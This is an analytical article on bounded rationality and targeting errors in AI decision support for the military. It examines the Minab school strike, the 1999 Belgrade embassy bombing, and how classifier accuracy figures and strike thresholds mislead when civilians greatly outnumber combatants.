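# Bounded rationality and error in AI decision support for military targeting

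## The targeting decision, the software that supports it, and the idea of bounded rationality

AI decision support for military targeting is software that uses artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets and rank options for the people who decide whether to strike. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all used it in war. Both the software and its users have limited information, time and capacity for calculation. Bounded rationality is decision-making under these limits, where an agent cannot work out the best choice and has to choose in some other way. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe decisions in firms and public offices. The idea also fits a military headquarters well, and it can be used to sort targeting errors by the limit that produced them.

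A commander might have to decide whether to let aircraft strike a building that an intelligence file lists as a weapons store. She needs to know whether the entry is correct and up to date, who is inside, who lives next door, and which weapon would destroy the contents without bringing down the block. She also has to judge how long she can spend finding out.

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, puts three duties on her. Distinction requires her to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Precautions requires her to take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, including weighing the information available from all sources. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that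 people must make these determinations and cannot hand them to a program, in the opening observations of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), its study of computers in military decision-making.

### What the software does

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) uses AI to analyse data and gives assessments, predictions or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition beyond that. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six functions of such a system. The system brings many kinds of data into one knowledge base, generates information suited to each user's job, and lets users build their own displays and reports. It automates steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending an order. It also shares the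 knowledge base with other authorised users and exchanges data directly with older military systems, so nobody has to retype it.

Most of that list is data handling. According to the same study, the main obstacle to extending these tools is getting access to information that individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets, which is harder than writing the software.

Computers helped with targeting long before machine learning. A traditional system follows rules that a programmer wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. For example, it can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from examples. It classifies an object as a missile based on how closely the object resembles things that people labelled as missiles in its training data. The ICRC also distinguishes outputs that describe from outputs that recommend.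 A description might identify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a recommendation might put 85% confidence on the vehicle being an enemy tank and propose long-range artillery as the best response. A recommendation rests on many more assumptions, and the person reading it sees few of them.

An AI-DSS differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person has to act between the system's output and the strike. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The same image-recognition program could serve in either, so the difference lies in how the program is used, which operators can sometimes change with a switch. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, deployed by US forces in the 1980s, contain rule-based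 programs that engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators turn that mode on.

Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" implies that the software helps. In some settings, the software may weaken people's role.

### The targeting cycle

American forces prepare and carry out strikes in a six-phase cycle. The names of the phases come from *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on joint targeting, and from a guide they issue to students of targeting.

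Phase 1 sets the end state and the commander's objectives. Software can distribute this guidance to the staffs who need it but can contribute little else. The objectives determine what will later count as a target worth striking, and nobody can infer that from sensor data.

The building enters the process in phase 2, target development and prioritization. Here the software receives satellite and drone imagery, intelligence reports, position data and sometimes social media posts. It returns an object's location, a label and a suggested priority. An analyst has to decide whether the label is right. Staff also check the building against the no-strike list, a register of places and objects that forces are supposed not to attack. According to a comment in NATO (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, objects can be listed for policy as well as legal reasons, so an attack on a listed object is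 not always illegal.

In recent US air operations, staffs did most of the coordination for this phase in Excel and PowerPoint, and different commands ended up with different versions of the same files. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such version errors can lead to civilian harm or strikes on friendly forces. A single shared database prevents these mismatches, but any wrong entry in it will appear at every command.

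Phase 3, capabilities analysis, matches the target to a weapon. The choice depends on whether the commander wants to make the building unusable temporarily, make it unusable permanently, or destroy what is inside. Programs use the building's structure, the weapon's properties and the surroundings to estimate the damage and the likely harm to civilians. This estimate can inform the judgement of whether that harm would be excessive, but it cannot settle it.

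In phase 4, the commander decides and assigns forces. An AI-DSS can propose a pairing of target, aircraft and munition, which the commander accepts, changes or refuses. Several earlier judgements have already determined most of what she sees at this point, although people usually picture this phase as "the decision". The ICRC observes that if the software has merged those judgements into one output, her role may shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan.

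Phase 5 covers mission planning and force execution. After approval, software can turn the plan into orders, radio frequencies and refuelling schedules, and send target data to the units that will fire. Crews and controllers still have to notice if the scene has changed. In the last phase, assessment, programs compare imagery and mission reports from before and after the strike, and analysts judge whether it worked and whether to strike again. Their findings inform the next round of targeting.

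How long targeting takes depends on the kind of target. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* introduced the current terms, deliberate targeting for planned targets and dynamic targeting for targets of opportunity. A deliberate air strike follows a 72-hour schedule that dates from the Vietnam War. Planners spend about 12 hours on objectives, 24 on the target list, 30 on matching weapons and aircraft to targets (partly in parallel with the list), and 6 on writing the orders. The last 12 hours fall between the finished order and the day of execution. A target that appears or moves during operations goes through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

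Air forces keep only a few aircraft on call for dynamic targets. If a commander suddenly wants dozens of planned targets struck within a day or two, there are too many for those aircraft, and it is too late to add them to the 72-hour plan. This problem is the strongest practical argument for faster planning software. *Beyond Targeting* describes, from one author's firsthand observation, how the problem repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

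The two routes are prone to different errors. Information about a deliberate target can become outdated between the check and the strike, while a dynamic target leaves little time for any check. Allies have not agreed on when the check should happen. Italy entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine under which forces must obtain positive identification during phase 5 only for dynamic targets, at the "fix" step. On that reading, a deliberate target may have been identified days before the weapon lands.

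### Systems in use

The best-documented AI-DSS is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply image recognition to drone video. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tested the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, by 2022 a team of 20 was using it for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This comparison of staff numbers does not measure how often either group was right.

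By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences. The version at US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Operators approve or reject proposed targets on screen, rank them and send the results to weapon systems. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven to locate and prioritise targets, and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

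Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that Gospel produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had previously produced 50 a year. Another system, Lavender, deals with people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They also said that the military approved its use with a reported error rate of about 10%. The Israeli military disputes this description. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine every target independently.

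Ukraine's Delta combines reports from many sources into a shared picture of the battlefield, so it helps mainly while forces are finding and developing targets. GIS Arta, also Ukrainian, is used later, nearer to firing. It takes a target's position and helps assign the target to artillery within range. Outsiders can't easily establish how much AI either program contains. Nadibaidze and colleagues found the same problem across the field, and noted that nobody without privileged access can say exactly what part the software played in a particular strike.

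### What an ideal chooser would need

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), began with the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory and listed what such a person would have to know. There is a set A of available actions and a set S of possible outcomes. For each action a, the chooser knows the outcomes that could follow, S_a, and the probability of each, P_a(s). A pay-off function V(s) gives every outcome a value. The chooser then takes the action with the highest expected value, that is, the action a for which

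Σ P_a(s) · V(s), summed over all outcomes s in S_a,

is largest. A more cautious chooser can drop the probabilities and take the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the max-min rule.

To use this scheme, a commander would need a set of options, A, that contains a strike tonight with a small bomb, a strike tomorrow, another day of surveillance, no strike, and any options her staff have not thought of. The set of possible outcomes, S, would have to include those in which the target file is wrong, and she would need a probability that a family has moved in since the last photograph. The value function, V, would have to rank every combination of destroyed rockets and dead neighbours consistently on one scale. Simon remarked that the scheme has no room for consequences that nobody anticipated.

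In 1955, Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity, though he acknowledged that he was arguing from common observation. After experiments had been done, he concluded in a review that people follow the theory when a gamble is very simple and transparent, but that many stop doing so when it is even slightly less simple.

### Satisficing

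Simon's replacement starts by simplifying the pay-off V(s) of each outcome s to 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The chooser looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, S′, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in S′. People usually examine options one at a time, so they take the first action that passes. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, then stopping.

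Simon's example is a man selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must answer each before he sees the next. He decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Stopping at an acceptable option can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

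Simon showed that the best acceptance price for a house on any given day equals the average price the seller can expect if he does not sell that day and sets his later prices optimally. To calculate it, the seller would need nearly complete information about future offers, which satisficing was meant to make unnecessary. A real seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts. An officer who sets the score above which software flags a building as a target has the same problem, but may never learn which of the flagged buildings were homes, whereas a house seller soon learns what buyers will pay.

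Satisficing guarantees a satisfactory outcome only if the chooser's list of possible outcomes, S_a, is right. If S_a leaves out the possibility that the building is now a school, a strike can pass every test and still kill children, whatever standard the chooser sets.

Simon also allowed for goals that have no common measure. Each goal gets its own minimum, and an option passes if it meets them all. A headquarters does something similar when it requires a minimum military value and also caps the expected number of civilian deaths. The legal duty of proportionality is harder to satisfy because it requires comparing the harm with the advantage in each attack, which two separate limits don't do.

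When satisfactory options are hard to find, people can also search more widely or lower their standards, and Simon expected people to differ in which they favored. Israel's military may have done both in Gaza. Its air force ran out of targets in the 2014 war, and in 2019 the military widened the search by creating a targets directorate, which came to use the Gospel. It may also have lowered its standards. An official who had worked on earlier operations told journalists that the homes of junior Hamas members had not been targets then, and believed that rank no longer mattered after October 2023. Simon thought that standards tend to rise when good options become easy to find. If the official is right, standards fell here even as targets became easier to find, probably because the demand for targets grew along with the supply.

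In a companion paper of 1956, Simon turned from the chooser to the environment. He imagined an animal that can see only a short way ahead and looks for food scattered at random. It can survive by wandering until it sees food, provided that food is common enough and the animal can store enough energy between meals. Such a simple rule works because the environment is favourable. War is unlikely to provide such an environment, since the opponent hides, deceives and changes habits on purpose. The ICRC warns that such behaviour can quickly make a system's training data obsolete.

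### Procedure and result

In a later paper, *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon distinguished two ways to judge a choice. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the chooser's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational if it comes from appropriate deliberation.

An experiment he cites shows how the two can differ. Subjects try to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Guessing X every time is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, which makes them right on only 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). On any single trial, though, a guess of O may still be right.

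The result of a strike doesn't by itself show whether the staff worked carefully. An investigator who looks only at results may praise careless staff who happened to hit a real weapons store, and blame careful staff who hit a family that no available source revealed. Investigators still need a record of results, because staff may follow exactly a procedure that often fails, and only that record will expose the problem. The duty of proportionality mainly concerns procedure, because it depends on the harm that a commander expected and the advantage that she anticipated. The harm that in fact followed is evidence about those expectations.

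### Three limits

The first limit is information. The commander does not know everything relevant about the building, and some of what she knows is out of date. Outdated information is the problem at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Software can search far more records than a person can, but it cannot return a fact that nobody collected or one that does not exist yet. In a summary of what commanders should expect from an AI-DSS, CSET gives the question "What will the enemy do?" as an example of uncertainty that no system can fully remove.

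Computation is a separate limit, because a person with all the facts may still be unable to work out what follows from them. Computers have this limit too, which Simon illustrated with the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a number of cities. A program could in principle find the best route by checking every possibility, but the possibilities multiply so fast that no computer could finish for large problems. Better programs have since solved some cases with tens of thousands of cities, but no known method solves every case efficiently. Assigning hundreds of targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers is the same kind of problem. An AI-DSS also gives its user the new computational task of checking its output.

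Simon mostly treated time as part of computation, measured by the number of steps a method needs. In targeting, time deserves separate treatment because the deadline is set by events outside the computation, such as a vehicle driving away or a fixed hour by which an order must go out. The ICRC reports some estimates that software could cut target search and analysis from hours to minutes, and shorter tasks from minutes to seconds. A commander can use the time saved to check the same target again or to move on to the next one.

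## Missing and outdated information: the Minab school strike

A target record starts as one analyst's judgement about a place on a particular day. She studies an image, decides that a compound is a naval base, and enters a label and coordinates in a database. A label that was right that day may be wrong five years later if the building has changed hands and nobody has updated the entry. Meanwhile, other staff copy the entry into target lists, planning files and software. An officer who finds the same label in three places may mistake it for three separate findings, although they all come from the same analyst. A program that later ranks the target will use the same wrong label.

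Errors accumulate in a list that nobody updates, even when the sites on it change slowly. Suppose that 1% of the military sites on a list are converted to civilian use each year (an invented figure). After ten years, about 90.4% of the entries (0.99¹⁰) are still right, and about 96 in every 1,000 are wrong.

Regular checks of every entry would prevent this, but they take a lot of work. In 2017, US intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and they needed more than a year to finish the critical ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In the mid-2010s, some of their data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old because Syria had long been a low priority.

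### The target database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the official US store of these records, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. Both systems are now in use, but the full changeover is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

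MIDB holds both the national target lists and the no-strike lists, so staff who compare a target with the no-strike list are partly comparing the database with itself. If no analyst has recorded that a barracks became a school, the building stays on the target list and off the no-strike list, and the comparison finds no conflict. These checks have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to fail on the same cases.

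Some of what analysts notice never gets into MIDB. People familiar with the systems told the Los Angeles Times that at least two tools analysts use to write remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to it, so someone had to transfer each remark.

### From naval compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, in the same compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese-language summary of a CNN report. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and one from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard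 as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, documented that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

The DIA still classed the building as a military target. Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces that label to the period when the site was part of the base.

At least one analyst noticed the change. In 2019, while looking at possible targets in Iran, the analyst wrote remarks about the site in a digital tool not linked to MIDB. The remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

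Those later reviews are harder to explain than the lost note. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls had been standing for about two years and the yard already had its play markings. If these reports are correct, even the old imagery could have exposed the error. A reviewer who checks only whether a building is still standing can confirm its entry without noticing that children now use the building, and the confirmation makes the old label look recently checked. No official has said publicly what the later reviewers were looking for.

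### The final weeks before the strike

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault on Iran, leaving US Central Command (Centcom) less time to finalize its targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in September, is the fullest account of what followed. It is based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

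Analysts could not update every record in time. They started with "high-level" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to US forces, and left old data in place for many fixed sites. This order makes sense for finding mobile weapons, since a launcher's recorded position can be out of date within hours. But it takes no account of how many civilians might die if a record is wrong. A fixed building beside a base, with its own gate onto the street, could be among the last records updated even if an error there would put many civilians at risk.

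Commanders had warning that the data was old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's reporting that the platform staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts that information needed verifying again. Yuan adds that both MIDB and MARS showed that Iranian target data needed updating before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two sources told CNN the reason was "expediency".

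The alert showed commanders that they had more targets than verified records, but it covered too much of the country's target list to single out the school. Commanders could have struck fewer places on the first day, started later, or accepted that some entries were wrong, and more processing would not have settled which to choose.

Centcom fed the Minab site into Maven along with the other candidates, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such a list, but much of this work now took minutes. The officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

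Target vetting, an optional step under US doctrine, might have caught the error. When a commander orders it, officials look at any new imagery and at disagreements over what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets, but whether it started the formal vetting process remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

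The second check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for less risky ways to strike it. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. None of these specialists looked at Minab. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site. A search for nearby schools would probably have revealed this one, but a specialist who looked only at MIDB would have found a base.

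### The strike and the dead

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, at least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds; Just Security counts three. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building was itself on a US target list (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). If so, the missiles hit the building planners had selected rather than straying from the base next door, and more accurate guidance would not have prevented the deaths.

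Sources differ on how many people died. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and counted at least 157 dead. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

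Other totals are higher. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths in total, so 168 is the number of children in one report and the number of all victims in the other. A letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released in July mentions at least 175 deaths. The counts of 156 and 157 deserve the most confidence, because one includes a full breakdown and the other is based on an attempt to name each person.

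### How much of this account is confirmed

Outsiders can examine the satellite images, the school's online traces, the victims' names, and pictures of the missile. A weapons analyst told Reuters that it was a type of Tomahawk, although he did not rule out a previously unknown missile.

Almost everything reported about events inside the US military comes from anonymous sources. That includes the 2019 note, the later reviews, the bypassed alerts, the missing civilian-harm review and staff's trust in Maven. Several news organisations have reported overlapping parts of the story, but they may share some sources. Officials who describe a failure may also prefer an explanation that blames another office.

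The US government has publicly conceded little. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. As of June, according to Airwars, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base. In July President Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake had led to the strike, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

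Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published it, and senior officials intended to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.

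The delay may also have kept lessons from the people still choosing targets. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, as the third stage of the assessment that closes the targeting cycle. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that as of early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. A US official defended the decision not to order the review, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and that Centcom then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers of the system.

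### Human error, reliance on AI, or neither

Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike. On 18 March, the news site Semafor published a rebuttal, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They described Minab as a deliberate target from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. They said analysts had missed the changes in the imagery, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Military lawyers examine such lists and would have had the site removed had they known it was a school, but they could judge it only by the description in the file.

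This explains the wrong label well. The analyst wrote the 2019 note before the Army first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020, so Maven cannot have created the error. It explains the last weeks before the strike less well. Albergotti wrote that the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, but the officials quoted in September said that Maven had processed this fixed target. He also argued that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A program set up to make those checks might well have found the school. But the US military already had advanced AI software in February 2026, and the school's record still had the wrong label after passing through it.

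The officials quoted in September put more weight on over-reliance on AI, as one cause among several. If staff thought Maven was checking how old the intelligence was, they had less reason to check it themselves. That would help explain why nobody caught the bad record at the end of the process. It does not explain where the record came from, and the evidence is thin. The officials spoke of "some" personnel, without saying how many or whether they would have checked more if they had not relied on the software. They had so little time that they might not have. Maven could also have contributed by letting Centcom process more targets, so that a site of modest importance made the first day's list. None of the officials has made that claim, but it would fit their account.

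Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that personnel often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract specifies them.

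Palantir's statement and the officials' complaint can both be true. Maven may have done everything its specification required while staff mistakenly relied on it for work it didn't do. Palantir has since added a function that checks for outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The company evidently thought such a check was possible and worth having, but this doesn't show that the earlier version was faulty.

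If the database entry had been correct, the school would almost certainly have been removed from the target list, whatever software Centcom used. Without Maven, the entry would still have been wrong, and hurried staff working in spreadsheets could have approved it too. The failure to maintain the record is therefore the strongest candidate for a necessary cause. If CNN's sources are right, the next strongest is the commanders' decision to go ahead with records they knew to be old. Reliance on AI probably made a late correction less likely, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome.

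Calling the cause "human error" can also make the strike sound less blameworthy than the evidence suggests. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake" because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Such an error can lead to a deadly strike even without AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave the American account to a committee of the House of Representatives that July.

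CIA officers had the agency's street address but had not confirmed its location. One of them estimated the location by comparing the address with known addresses on parallel streets, but arrived at the embassy's location instead. Soldiers use a similar method to find their position on a map, but it is unreliable for finding addresses because street numbers need not run evenly from one street to the next.

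Later checks should have caught this. The Chinese had moved to the new building in 1996, and many American diplomats had visited them there. But the military and intelligence databases still placed the embassy at its old address across the river, and the maps the officers used did not show the new one. When staff used software to check the coordinates against the list of protected sites, they found no embassy there. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement agency and told colleagues, though he did not suspect it was an embassy. His doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop the strike.

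China rejected this explanation, and some journalists later argued that the attack was deliberate. If Tenet's account is right, Belgrade and Minab have a good deal in common. In both cases, a civilian building had been in open use for years, several reviews relied on an outdated database, and an analyst's doubts did not reach the commanders.

In Belgrade, an officer worked out the wrong location for a real military target, and the outdated embassy record did not reveal the error. In Minab, the outdated record was itself the reason for the attack. Even a slow process with few targets can fail when all its checks use the same data. The Belgrade target was the only one the CIA had proposed in that war, so officers did not have to rush through a list of a thousand.

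### What more processing can repair

Information theory puts a limit on what software can recover from a bad record. Let X be the present use of a building, Y the data that a program receives, and Z the program's output. If the program knows about the building only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This result is known as the data processing inequality. A better program can make fuller use of Y, but it cannot extract anything about the building that Y does not contain. If Y is a ten-year-old entry labelled "naval facility", then no amount of computation will turn up the school.

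Software can still calculate how old the entry is and how often entries of that age are wrong. With the invented rate of 1% a year, it could give every ten-year-old record roughly a 10% chance of error. It could then list the sites that most need a new photograph, starting with those in populated areas, so that the few available analysts would at least check the records where a mistake would kill the most people.

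The information that mattered at Minab existed outside the target database. An analyst had recorded changes at the site, commercial satellites had photographed the playground, and the school had a public website. Even a simple search might have been enough to find the school. Connecting any of these sources to the database would have added to Y and so raised the limit on what a program could find. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target data with public sites such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. The Pentagon announced an AI project along these lines in June 2026.

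Such a comparison would have its own errors. Public maps can also be outdated, and a listing for a shop that closed years ago might delay a legitimate strike. An opponent who knew about the check could list a barracks as a clinic. Staff would have to resolve each discrepancy by examining the site again, which takes time, and comparing more sources will produce more discrepancies.

A connected database also depends on someone acting on what it shows. If CNN's sources are right, commanders received the alerts about old Iranian data, and the strikes still went ahead. An additional alert about the school might have been harder to dismiss because it would have included a specific building and reason. It could also have gone unread because nobody had time to get through a long list of alerts.

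Homes are harder to check than schools. A family that moved in last week won't have a website, as a school might, and may not appear in any database that a military can search. Somebody has to observe the house again before the strike to find out about them, and that information may be out of date by the next evening.

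## Classification errors and what an accuracy figure means

The database entry for the Minab school had the wrong label. Most people and many objects in a war zone have no label at all, so an AI-DSS has to infer one from indirect signs, such as the outline of a vehicle or the numbers a man calls. Some of these inferences will be wrong even if all the data is current. Armed forces and journalists often sum up the errors in a single figure, such as "90% accurate", which can mean several very different things.

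### From data to score to nomination

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. In many successive layers, it multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results, and it then produces a score for each class, for example 0.87 for "tank" and 0.09 for "lorry". Training sets the weights by adjusting them slightly after each labelled photograph to bring the scores closer to the label.

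A classifier for people works in much the same way, with facts about each person (features) in place of the photograph. In a simple version, the program adds up the weights of all the features that apply to someone and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the program starts everyone at −4, then adds 2 for sharing a chat group with a known militant and 1.5 for changing phones often (these weights are invented). Someone with neither feature scores about 0.02, and someone with both scores 0.38. The score measures how closely a person resembles people whom analysts labelled as fighters, so the higher score is no evidence that the person with both features has ever fought.

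People then choose a decision threshold, and the system nominates everyone who scores at or above it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story built on real technologies, describes a town where an army rates residents from 1 to 10 and classes those at 7 or above as enemy personnel. One resident, Christo, scores exactly 7, partly because of his calls, online contacts and journeys near a base. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. If the threshold had been 8, the same evidence would not have made him a target.

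Lowering the threshold finds more combatants and also nominates more civilians. A better classifier makes this trade-off less severe, but some errors will remain at any threshold as long as some civilians score higher than some combatants.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the share of nominations that are right

A false positive is a civilian person or object that the system classes as a military target, and a false negative is a military target that it misses. Sensitivity is the share of combatants that the system nominates, and specificity is the share of civilians that it leaves off the list. Precision is the share of nominations that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of combatants among everyone screened.

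Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 (2%) are combatants and 98,000 are civilians. With a sensitivity of 90%, the system finds 1,800 of the combatants. The table compares two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants nominated | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Combatants missed | 200 | 200 |
| Civilians nominated | 9,800 | 980 |
| Share of nominations that are right | 15.5% | 65% |

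In the first column, the system classifies 90% of people correctly, yet more than five out of six people on its list are civilians. Civilians outnumber combatants so heavily that misclassifying 10% of them adds far more names to the list than correctly identifying 90% of the combatants. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide here because a program that nominated nobody would classify 98% of the population correctly.

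The general formula, with base rate b, is

precision = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)).

If analysts use the same system only on people they already have good reason to suspect, half of whom are combatants, its precision rises from 15.5% to 90%. A test on suspects can therefore greatly overstate how precise the system will be on a whole population.

### How certain a commander would need to be

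Decision theory offers a way to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is a combatant, L1 the loss from a wrongful strike and L2 the loss from missing a real target. A strike has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × L2. Striking has the lower expected loss if

(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2,

which rearranges to

p > L1 / (L1 + L2).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Conversely, a headquarters that strikes at 90% is acting as if a wrongful strike were at most nine times as bad as a missed target, even if nobody there has compared the two. Striking everyone on the list in the first column of the table would be justified only if a missed combatant were more than 5.4 times as bad as a dead civilian.

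The formula leaves out bystanders, who may die even when the target is a combatant. If C is the expected loss from their deaths, the condition becomes

p > (L1 + C) / (L1 + L2).

Once C is as large as L2, the right-hand side is at least 1 and no degree of certainty about the target justifies the strike. The formula also includes only two options, although a commander can often wait and look again. If the target is likely to be there tomorrow, waiting makes L2 smaller, which raises the threshold for striking now.

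Someone also has to choose L1 and L2, which raises Simon's problem of goals that have no common measure. The law does not simply let commanders trade one loss against the other, because it presumes people to be civilians, as Human Rights Watch (2024) points out in its analysis of Israel's digital tools. Even an agreed ratio would be of little use if classifications the software rated 95% likely to be correct were correct only 70% of the time.

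### Lavender

Public knowledge of Lavender, the Israeli system that assesses people, comes mostly from anonymous officers. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham with the magazine's sister publication, Local Call. His six sources said the system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had given it data on known operatives, and it searched for people with similar features.

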